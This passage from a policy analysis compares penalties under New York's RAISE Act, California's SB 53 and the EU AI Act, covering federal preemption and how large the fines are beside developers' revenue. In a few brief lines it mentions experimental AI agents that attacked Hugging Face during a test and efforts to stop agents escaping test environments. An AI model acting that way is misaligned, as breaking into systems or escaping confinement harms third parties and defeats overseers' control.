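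New York can still punish some conduct that California can't, because its penalty clause enforces stricter duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical, but New York's must go into detail. A framework that left the response to dangerous test results entirely to managers might therefore comply with California's law but not New York's.

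New York also has a shorter reporting deadline than California. A developer that has good reason on a Monday to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred must report it by Thursday. If it reports a week later, it is on time in California but liable in New York. The shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's narrow definition, which a repeat of the Hugging Face attack might not meet.

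Like SB 53's clause, section 1427 provides only for monetary penalties, so an attorney general would need another law to make a company change how it tests its models.

### What makes a violation "subsequent"

The act triples the cap for a "subsequent" violation but does not define the word. Suppose that a developer releases four frontier models in 2027 without a transparency report for any of them, and the attorney general sues over all four at the end of the year. The maximum depends on how a court reads the clause:

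- If every violation after the first is subsequent, the maximum is $1 million for the first release and $3 million for each of the other three, or $10 million.
- If a violation is subsequent only when a court has already ruled on an earlier one, all four are first violations and the maximum is $4 million.

The wording supports the higher figure. The clause refers to a first "violation" rather than a first judgment, and it sets both amounts in a sentence about a single civil action. If the legislature had meant to require an earlier judgment, it could easily have written "after a court has found a violation".

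The RAISE Act probably doesn't require an earlier judgment before the higher cap for repeat violations applies, although no court has considered the question. A developer could argue that the higher cap makes most sense as a punishment for ignoring a warning, and that a company that misread an unclear duty four times before anyone objected hasn't ignored one. Courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a penalty clause in the defendant's favor. This is a reasonable argument about how much the company should pay, but the judge can already take an honest mistake into account when assessing severity.

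If a violation counts as a repeat only after an earlier judgment, a developer could settle its first case without admitting anything and still face only the $1 million cap for its next violation. The attorney general would then want every settlement to state that it counts as a first violation.

Some cases are awkward on either reading. A developer with neither a framework nor a registration on 1 January 2027 would have two failures that began on the same day, so neither would be the later one. The act also sets no period after which an old violation stops counting, so a late report in 2027 could triple the penalty cap for a false statement in 2035.

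### Registration and the daily penalty

Large frontier developers must register with DIGIT before operating a frontier model in New York. A company that only hosts, licenses or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

The disclosure statement to DIGIT must give the developer's names and addresses, three contacts for official inquiries, and its main owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must list only owners of 50 percent or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information changes materially.

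New York can penalize companies that fail to register, and the penalty is $1,000 a day, according to the clause reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). At that rate, a developer's penalty would take almost three years to reach $1 million.

A developer that doesn't pay its share of the costs can owe "an amount equal to the assessments owed". Because the phrase appears in a list of penalties, fees and costs, it could either let DIGIT collect the debt or double what the developer owes.

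The daily penalty applies "in addition to any other penalty" under the act. The attorney general could therefore argue that a missing disclosure statement is also a missing document under section 1427, which would expose the developer to a penalty of up to $1 million from the first day. The developer would answer that the act sets a separate, much smaller penalty for failing to register, and that the act refers to "filing" this statement but "transmitting" other documents. Both arguments are plausible. Which one prevails matters because $1,000 a day alone gives a company of this size almost no reason to register.

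A drafting error could also cause trouble, because the daily penalty applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term the act does not define, though it does define frontier models and large frontier developers. A court would probably take the phrase to mean a large developer's frontier model, since the rest of the section is about those.

DIGIT must publish a list of registered developers, so the public can see who is missing. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

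The act gives DIGIT no power to refuse a complete statement because it considers a model dangerous, or to cancel a registration after an accident, so registration is not a license.

### How DIGIT and the attorney general divide the work

DIGIT receives the incident reports and risk summaries, and the attorney general brings the lawsuits. Infobae notes that members of the public can also report suspected incidents, but, as in California, the office is only required to review the developers' reports.

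DIGIT "shall consider" sending reports and summaries to the attorney general's office "as appropriate", but DIGIT makes the final decision, so the attorney general may never see a report that shows a violation. New York's rule is still slightly stronger than California's, which does not require the Office of Emergency Services to consider sending reports to the attorney general. Reports remain exempt from New York's public records law after DIGIT passes them on.

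DIGIT also has more control over developers' schedules, because it must agree to any timetable for risk summaries other than the quarterly one.

DIGIT's broadest power is to write rules. It can adopt regulations to implement the act and can consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include requiring developers to report what happened after an incident and to send their frameworks to the office. The attorney general could argue that the act itself requires any document required by such a rule, so a developer that failed to produce one would face the same penalties. DIGIT could therefore increase the number of possible violations, but it could not raise the penalty caps, and the act gives it no clear authority to set a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

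Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that DIGIT, like its Californian counterpart, can also approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for reporting incidents. A developer that chose a federal standard would have to send DIGIT copies of its federal reports.

From 2028, DIGIT must publish a yearly report with any changes to the law it recommends and anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

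### The attorney general's AI unit

Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, help other investigators in her office and develop policy proposals. She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to head it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

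The unit will sit within the Economic Justice Division and work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). At the end of November, the Attorney General's office was still looking for lawyers to staff it. The unit appears to be the first state enforcement team in the country to focus solely on AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

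The unit will also enforce New York's laws on companion chatbots, on disclosing artificial performers and on intimate images, as well as the SHIELD Act, which requires businesses to secure personal data. Those laws affect many more companies and people than the RAISE Act does, so enforcing them will limit the time the unit can spend on frontier cases.

The broad remit is also useful because one incident can break several laws. If a developer's agents broke into a company holding New Yorkers' data, the attorney general might have no RAISE Act claim but could still investigate under other laws. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* reports that James's office also intends to use the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking and other unauthorized computer access.

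In September, James asked people who work at AI companies to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. Employees are probably her best source on whether a developer follows its own framework. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, so employees who report would have to rely on the portal's confidentiality or on other employment laws.

### Preparations before January 2027

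Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September, little more than three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). She also said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Such a requirement would probably need new legislation, because DIGIT's rulemaking power is mainly about carrying out the act and collecting information.

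The registration portal opened on 10 November, which gave developers just over seven weeks to register. DFS has also published guidance on the risk summaries. Developers must send these within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The first summary is therefore due by 30 April 2027, unless DIGIT agrees to a different schedule. This deadline will be an early test of DIGIT's enforcement because a missing summary is easy to notice.

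On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university. She had announced it in January with $55 million in donations and capital. About 80 researchers will test AI systems for safety, security, privacy and resistance to manipulation, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, a co-chair of the center, said it could work on ways to stop agents from escaping their test environments.

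The center will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, and its tests could produce evidence for the attorney general. If a company reported that its model refused to help build weapons, but the researchers easily got it to help, the state would have grounds to ask whether the company's statement was misleading.

Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. The center will therefore not see unreleased models, which is a serious limit because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental ones inside a test. DIGIT will receive confidential summaries about internal use, but the act allows it to share them only with other governmental entities, and it is unclear whether a research center at a state university counts as one.

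### How the caps fell from $10 million and $30 million

The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 capped penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final caps are $1 million and $3 million. Government Technology reported the lower figures when Hochul signed the bill in December, so they were already part of the deal by then.

The June version also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the attorney general could have sued over the release itself. The final act has no such ban, so a company that releases a dangerous model no longer faces the threat of a $10 million penalty for doing so and might not be violating the act at all. The June version also defined safety incidents more broadly. An earlier National Law Review article lists the escape or theft of model weights,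 critical failures of technical controls and unauthorized use of a model. The Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable under that definition.

The governor publicly justified the changes as making the law consistent with California's. She said it would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government failed to act. She signed it a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

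Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards. Critics outside the industry also objected. While the June version awaited the governor's signature, Reason Foundation argued in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the bill gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable, and warned that legislators would have little say as safety standards developed.

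This objection had some force when each violation could cost $10 million and the standard was as vague as "unreasonable risk", because a developer could not be sure in advance that a release was lawful. Removing that standard answered most of the objection, since a company can tell whether it has published a report. The argument for consistency doesn't explain the lower caps either. Shared definitions and documents save a developer work in both states, but a company that complies pays no penalty, whatever the cap. Industry pressure explains the amounts better.

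The sponsors could still claim to have gone further than California. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* emphasizes DIGIT, a dedicated office that developers' fees will fund and that can issue regulations. The Reason Foundation's concern about executive power now applies more to DIGIT than to the attorney general, although the office's rules are mostly limited to implementation and disclosure.

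The December text, including the old penalty caps, may have been in force for eight days. Under its own wording, it was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after becoming law. On 27 March, Hochul signed the chapter amendment, which replaced the text and moved the start to 2027.

### What a financial regulator adds

New York's DIGIT office has the job of administering the RAISE Act, which should make ordinary failures easier to find than in California. There, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which has many other duties. DIGIT's staff will expect a summary from every registered developer each quarter, so they will notice when one is missing. Over time, they can also compare companies' reports and ask why one company never reports an incident. The California agency could do the same, but SB 53 gives it no register of developers to check against.

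DIGIT can also write a rule if the first frameworks prove too vague to assess. The rule could specify the information required, so developers would know what the attorney general might later call a violation. In California, only a court case or a new law can settle such questions.

Funding may be DIGIT's most durable advantage. DFS charges developers for all direct and indirect costs of administering the act, so DIGIT can grow without competing for tax revenue. The act requires "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify whether to divide the costs equally or by a measure such as revenue. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten developers paid equal shares, each would owe $1 million a year, the same amount as the maximum penalty for a first violation. If one developer stayed off the register, the others might have to pay more, which gives them a reason to report it.

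An office funded by developers may become too sympathetic to them. Compulsory assessments reduce this risk because developers can't withhold them in protest. But the assessments probably don't cover the attorney general's lawsuits, since DFS levies them for the cost of administering the act. DIGIT could therefore have plenty of money to collect evidence of violations while the ASSET Unit struggles to pay for the cases.

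DFS also has experience penalizing large companies, including fining banks and other financial firms for misconduct and weak cybersecurity. But its authority over banks rests on its power to license and inspect them, and the RAISE Act gives DIGIT neither power. DIGIT's staff cannot enter a laboratory or question its engineers, and they cannot demand its internal test results unless a new reporting rule lets them.

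DIGIT will also have no independent audits to rely on. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed a yearly independent audit among the act's requirements, but the final text does not require one. Illinois's frontier AI law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent audits, which could reveal broken promises that DIGIT would miss.

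## Federal and trade pressure that could block the sanctions

California and New York can collect penalties only while SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain valid. Since December 2025, the Trump administration has used lawsuits and funding threats to try to stop states from regulating AI, and has asked Congress to preempt (override) state AI laws. By early December 2026, it had apparently not sued over either act, and neither chamber of Congress had passed a bill that year to override them. The US government has no legal power over the EU's fines, but it can retaliate through trade.

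### The executive order of December 2025

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from BEAD, a federal broadband grant program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

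The Justice Department announced the task force in January 2026 and merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force in October. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new body took over the old one's staff and open matters. It also coordinates the civil suits the department brings over AI. But its founding memorandum, as described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, is mostly about criminals, fraud and foreign states that misuse AI. The department can still sue a state, though this may now be a lower priority.

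The federal government's one prominent court fight with a state over AI regulation ended without a ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced the act with a law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. A lawsuit can therefore weaken a state law even if the federal government never proves its case.

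A White House letter was enough to stop a frontier AI bill in Utah. HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

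California and New York are harder to pressure in this way because their laws have already passed. SB 53 is also a less obvious target than Colorado's act was, because it mainly requires disclosure and had Anthropic's support.

### Why the order cannot void a state law

Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and federal laws take priority over state law. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials and is not one of these three, so it can displace state law only if the president is using a power that the Constitution or Congress has given him. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure, even though he issued it to carry out an international court's judgment.

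No federal statute gives the president power over state AI laws, so SB 53 has remained in force since his executive order. A developer that stopped filing reports because of the order would still owe the penalty.

Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only if Congress has given them authority over the subject. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would preempt a law like Colorado's to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Policy statements generally set out an agency's view and do not bind courts. The preemption argument also applies poorly to SB 53, since the FTC's ban on deception hardly conflicts with a duty to publish accurate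 safety reports.

States can also challenge the threat to withhold broadband money by arguing that the president may not add his own conditions to federal spending, which Congress controls. In 2018 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument when the first Trump administration tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration authorities. Even if the order's condition is lawful, a state can keep its AI law by giving up the money. In March, Senator Brian Schatz and five other senators introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would cancel the order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026).

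### What a court challenge would argue

The order suggests two grounds for suing, interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal rules, and leaves room for others.

The commerce argument is that a state may not unduly burden trade with other states, and SB 53 does so because it in effect regulates model development across the country. The Supreme Court made such arguments harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a Californian rule on pork that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, and publishing a document is a light burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. New York's registration rule is more vulnerable to the argument because it bars unregistered developers from operating in the state.

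To argue that a state law conflicts with federal law, a challenger must identify a federal rule that the state law contradicts or obstructs. Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act have little to conflict with.

Free speech is probably the most promising ground for challenging the two acts. Both require companies to publicly describe how they judge and manage catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that this forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The state would answer that safety reports contain facts about a company's own product, which governments often require companies to disclose. That argument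 is stronger for test results than for a company's judgment of which risks are acceptable. Confidential incident reports would be easier to defend than published frameworks, so a court might strike down only some of the duties.

A developer can raise these objections as a defense when an attorney general seeks a penalty, without suing first. The first SB 53 case could therefore become a test of the whole act, which gives the attorney general a reason to start with a clear violation, such as a missing report.

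### What Congress could do

Congress can override the state laws by statute, as the tech industry has sought. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. The White House asked Congress again on 20 March 2026, with a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

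The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold that California and New York use (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Most of the duties that the state penalties enforce fall within those areas. The bill would also endanger Illinois's SB 315, a frontier AI law whose audit requirement takes effect in 2027.

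California could argue that SB 53's duties, in force since January 2026, are not "new". Developers would reply that "new" covers any obligation beyond the federal ones. If they were right, the attorney general could penalize almost nothing under SB 53. The bill would preserve generally applicable law, however, so claims like those in California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive.

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would set a floor, preempting state laws that protect the public less than the federal act and leaving stronger ones in place. The full text was not yet public at the end of November. The effect on state laws would depend heavily on whether courts compared whole laws or single clauses. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were seven days, for instance, a clause-by-clause comparison would keep New York's 72-hour deadline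 and displace California's 15-day one. It is also unclear how a floor would treat a state law with strict duties but a low cap on penalties.

Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan's position is stronger since the November elections, which gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced.

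In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar negotiated over an AI bill. It would have required developers to show that they take reasonable care and stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that senators then left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

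The state laws will most likely stay in force in 2027. Democrats have little reason to pass the kind of preemption the White House wants, and they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto of their own version. A compromise is possible, but a developer that ignores SB 53 in the hope that Congress will cancel its penalties is making a poor bet.

### Federal bills with penalties of their own

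Several federal proposals would impose larger penalties than the states can, mostly by charging for each day of a breach.

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, from the Democrats Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, would require safety testing before release, as reported by Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*. Its penalties are reportedly up to $250,000 per violation per day, a figure to treat as provisional.
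- A 2025 bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would charge $1 million for every day that a model above 10^26 operations runs without federal clearance, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A later Senate draft has a similar penalty of at least $1 million a day for developers that skip mandatory evaluations, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.
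- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to throttle or shut down a model that causes catastrophic harm. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, as Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports.
- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million a day for the June draft by the same two sponsors.

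A violation that continued for 30 days would cost a company up to $7.5 million under the Warner bill at the reported rate, $30 million under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and $600 million under the Kill Switch Act. Under SB 53, the maximum would still be $1 million if a court counted it as a single violation. The Kill Switch Act's rate applies only to a company that defies an order in an emergency, so it would not cover a late or misleading report.

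None of these bills is close to becoming law. Warner tried to pass his in the Senate within about a week of introducing it, but a Republican's objection blocked it (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Passing a bill that quickly usually requires every senator's consent, so the objection is weak evidence of how a full vote would go.

### One national standard?

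Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. At a debate on 1 December, he said that states could define AI products differently and that conflicting rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The economist estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general.

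The argument that state laws burden developers is weaker for frontier laws. California's and New York's laws share most of their wording, and a developer that meets New York's reporting deadline also meets California's. Small businesses don't owe these civil penalties. The burden would grow if many more states passed frontier laws with different audits and forms, which is more likely now that Democrats have won full control of six more state governments.

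A better argument for a national law is that the federal government could do things the states have not, such as testing models with classified information, stopping a dangerous project and setting penalties large enough to matter to a very large company. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, and even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave them to the federal government.

Opponents reply that Congress keeps failing to pass anything, so preemption could remove the state rules and put nothing in their place. In the same debate, Fiefia criticized a three-year freeze on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. That would give companies most of the consistency they ask for if the federal rules were strong enough that few states saw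 a need to go further. A freeze without federal duties would suit only developers that prefer to have no duties.

### US pressure on European fines

The United States began objecting to European fines before the AI Office could impose any. In a February 2025 memorandum, Trump described foreign fines on American technology companies as extortion and threatened to respond with tariffs. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion that September for abusing its position in online advertising, he threatened to open a case under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US trade representative investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and respond with tariffs or restrictions on services.

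The threats became more specific in December 2025, after the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US trade representative's office named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. The Commission answered that its rules apply equally to every company operating in the EU, and that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market.

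Only the Commission or the Court of Justice can annul an EU fine. But the Commission has wide discretion over whether to open a case and how much to demand, and US trade threats can influence both. Its Google decision reportedly came several days late because the EU's trade commissioner had raised concerns. The Commission still imposed the fine, so the threat affected the timing more than the result.

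AI may be a harder case, because Europe depends on American models, and an EU official has admitted that this could make the EU hesitate. Instead of a large fine, the Commission could accept binding commitments from a provider under Article 93 or set a fine well below the cap, and outsiders would struggle to prove that trade was the reason. A fine over the July hacking incidents might be easier to defend abroad than one over copyright summaries, because California is suing OpenAI over the same incidents and Washington could hardly present the complaint as purely European. The Commission has not yet fined any model provider under the AI Act, so neither side has had to act on its position.

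## How large the maximum penalties are beside the developers' revenues

If the state penalties survive in court and in Congress, and the Commission is willing to fine American companies, the effect of these penalties will depend on how much a developer can gain by breaking the rules. A possible $1 million penalty gives a developer good reason to file a report that costs a few thousand dollars to write, but little reason to delay a model that could earn tens of millions of dollars in its first week.

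### The expected penalty

Economists usually compare a penalty with a gain by using a model that Gary Becker proposed in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In this model, people commit an offense if its expected utility is greater than what they could get by using their time and resources in some other way. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome to the offender, weighted by its probability. Becker's formula is:

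EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

- EU is the expected utility of the offense.
- p is the probability of conviction.
- f is the punishment, expressed as a sum of money.
- Y is the offender's income from the offense.
- U is the utility function, which gives the value of any sum of money to the offender.

For a company that cares only about profit, losing a dollar matters exactly as much as gaining one, so the formula shrinks to Y − p × f. Let G be the extra profit that the company makes by breaking a rule instead of complying, and F the penalty. The penalty then deters the company only if:

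p × F > G

The left side is the expected penalty. Dividing both sides by F gives p > G ÷ F. If the gain is larger than the penalty, G ÷ F is above 1, so even certain punishment would not deter the company.

The probability p is the chance that a regulator learns of the breach, decides to bring a case, and then wins or settles it. If each step has a one-in-two chance, p is one in eight, and a $1 million penalty has an expected value of $125,000. Nobody can yet estimate p from experience, because no developer is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules on models, and the RAISE Act has not taken effect.

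### What the caps amount to

The EU cap depends on turnover in a completed financial year, but most revenue figures in the news are run rates, which scale up a recent month or quarter to a full year. A fast-growing company's run rate can be several times its turnover for the last completed year.

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, takes this figure from the company's leaked accounts, which he describes as audited and says the Financial Times verified. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, gives the same figure, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. A cap of three percent of 2025 revenue is about $392 million. Using OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025, which RTÉ gives as $21.4 billion, would put the cap at about $640 million,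 over 60 percent too high.

Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), which summarizes the registration statement the company filed before its planned stock market listing. Based on that revenue, the company's maximum EU penalty is about $138 million.

Four times the revenue of the third quarter of 2025 gives a reasonable estimate of that year's turnover for Meta and for Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet's revenue in that quarter was $102.35 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026), and Meta's was $51.24 billion, according to Meta (2026). An error of $10 billion in either estimate would change the cap by only $300 million. The figure for Alphabet's cap also depends on the Commission counting the parent company's revenue, and Article 101 does not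 settle whether it would.

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | EU cap | Latest run rate | EU cap as a share of run rate | Time to take in $1 million at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion (leaked accounts) | $392 million | $50 billion | 0.8% | 10.5 minutes |
| Anthropic | $4.585 billion (registration statement) | $138 million | $68 billion | 0.2% | 7.7 minutes |
| Alphabet | about $409 billion (estimate) | about $12.3 billion | $510 billion | 2.4% | 1 minute |
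| Meta | about $205 billion (estimate) | about $6.1 billion | $258 billion | 2.4% | 2 minutes |

The run rates for Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are four times their revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The newspaper warns that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so a direct comparison is rough. The OpenAI figure is for the end of November. It comes from a Wall Street Journal report with unnamed sources, which Reuters could not immediately verify, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

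Two months earlier, Mills (2026) reported a higher figure for OpenAI in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, citing unnamed sources familiar with the company's finances. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI would take in about $133,000 a minute. That would cover California's $1 million maximum for one violation in about 7.5 minutes and New York's $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in about 22.5 minutes.

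The annualized figure of $70 billion is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. It implies about $5.8 billion in September alone, which would leave only $2.1 billion a month for July and August, slightly less than the monthly average in the second quarter. The annualized $50 billion that Reuters reported for September fits the quarterly total much better. At that rate, OpenAI would take in $1 million in about 10.5 minutes and $3 million in about half an hour. The conclusion is much the same at either rate.

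Comparing penalties with revenue understates their size, because a company pays fines out of what remains after its costs. Alphabet's net profit in the third quarter was $26.17 billion, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). At that rate, the maximum EU fine of 3 percent of turnover would take about six weeks of profit to pay, compared with 11 days of revenue. Alphabet would earn $1 million of profit in about five minutes. The choice between revenue and profit therefore matters for the EU cap, but the state caps are tiny for Alphabet either way.

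American developers have agreed to pay much larger sums under other laws. Anthropic's costs for 2025 included a $1.5 billion settlement of the Bartz case, which authors had brought over its use of pirated books. That is almost eleven times its EU cap and 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. In August 2026, Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health, with payments of up to about $18.59 billion, an average of about $357 million per attorney general. State enforcers can therefore obtain very large sums from technology companies, though not under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Both acts leave other state laws in force, so a developer weighing a dangerous shortcut should include such claims in F.

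### The €15 million floor

The fixed sum of €15 million sets the cap only for companies with turnover below €500 million. All four companies in the table are far above that level, though Anthropic passed it only recently. Its 2024 revenue was $386 million, and 3 percent of that is under $12 million, so the fixed sum would have set its cap if the Commission had been able to fine it in 2025.

The maximum fine is one and a half times annual revenue for a provider with revenue of €10 million, and about 11 days of revenue for Alphabet. The Commission would have to keep a small company's fine proportionate, so it is very unlikely to impose the maximum on one.

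### The growth lag

The cap is based on the previous year's turnover, so it is a smaller share of current revenue when a company grows quickly. If current revenue is *k* times the turnover that sets the cap, the maximum fine is 3 ÷ *k* percent of current revenue. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was 3.8 times its 2025 turnover, so its cap is about 0.8 percent of current revenue instead of 3 percent, or less than three days of revenue. Anthropic's run rate was almost 15 times its 2025 turnover, so its cap equals about 18 hours of current revenue.

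Higher estimates of OpenAI's revenue make little difference. Its run rate in 2025 was about $20 billion, and three percent of that is $600 million, which is still under 0.9 percent of a $70 billion run rate.

Because of the lag, the sales lost by withdrawing from the EU market would also exceed the maximum fine much sooner. For OpenAI, at a run rate of $50 billion and assuming 20 percent of its sales are in the EU, this would take about 14 days, compared with 55 for a company with steady revenue.

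On the natural reading of Article 101, a decision in 2027 would use turnover from 2026, which would raise the cap. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $17 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total will be about $50 billion and the cap about $1.5 billion, eleven times the previous cap. OpenAI's revenue would be roughly $35 billion and its cap a little over $1 billion, assuming about $6 billion of revenue in the first quarter and a fourth quarter at the November rate.

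A developer that breaks a rule today would probably not be fined for at least a year, and by then its turnover may be several times higher, while its gain from the breach would date from when it was smaller. This weakens the objection that the EU cap is too small for fast-growing companies. The lag between the year whose turnover sets the cap and the fine matters most if the Commission acts quickly. A company whose revenue falls would face a cap based on its earlier, higher revenue.

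### A release one week early

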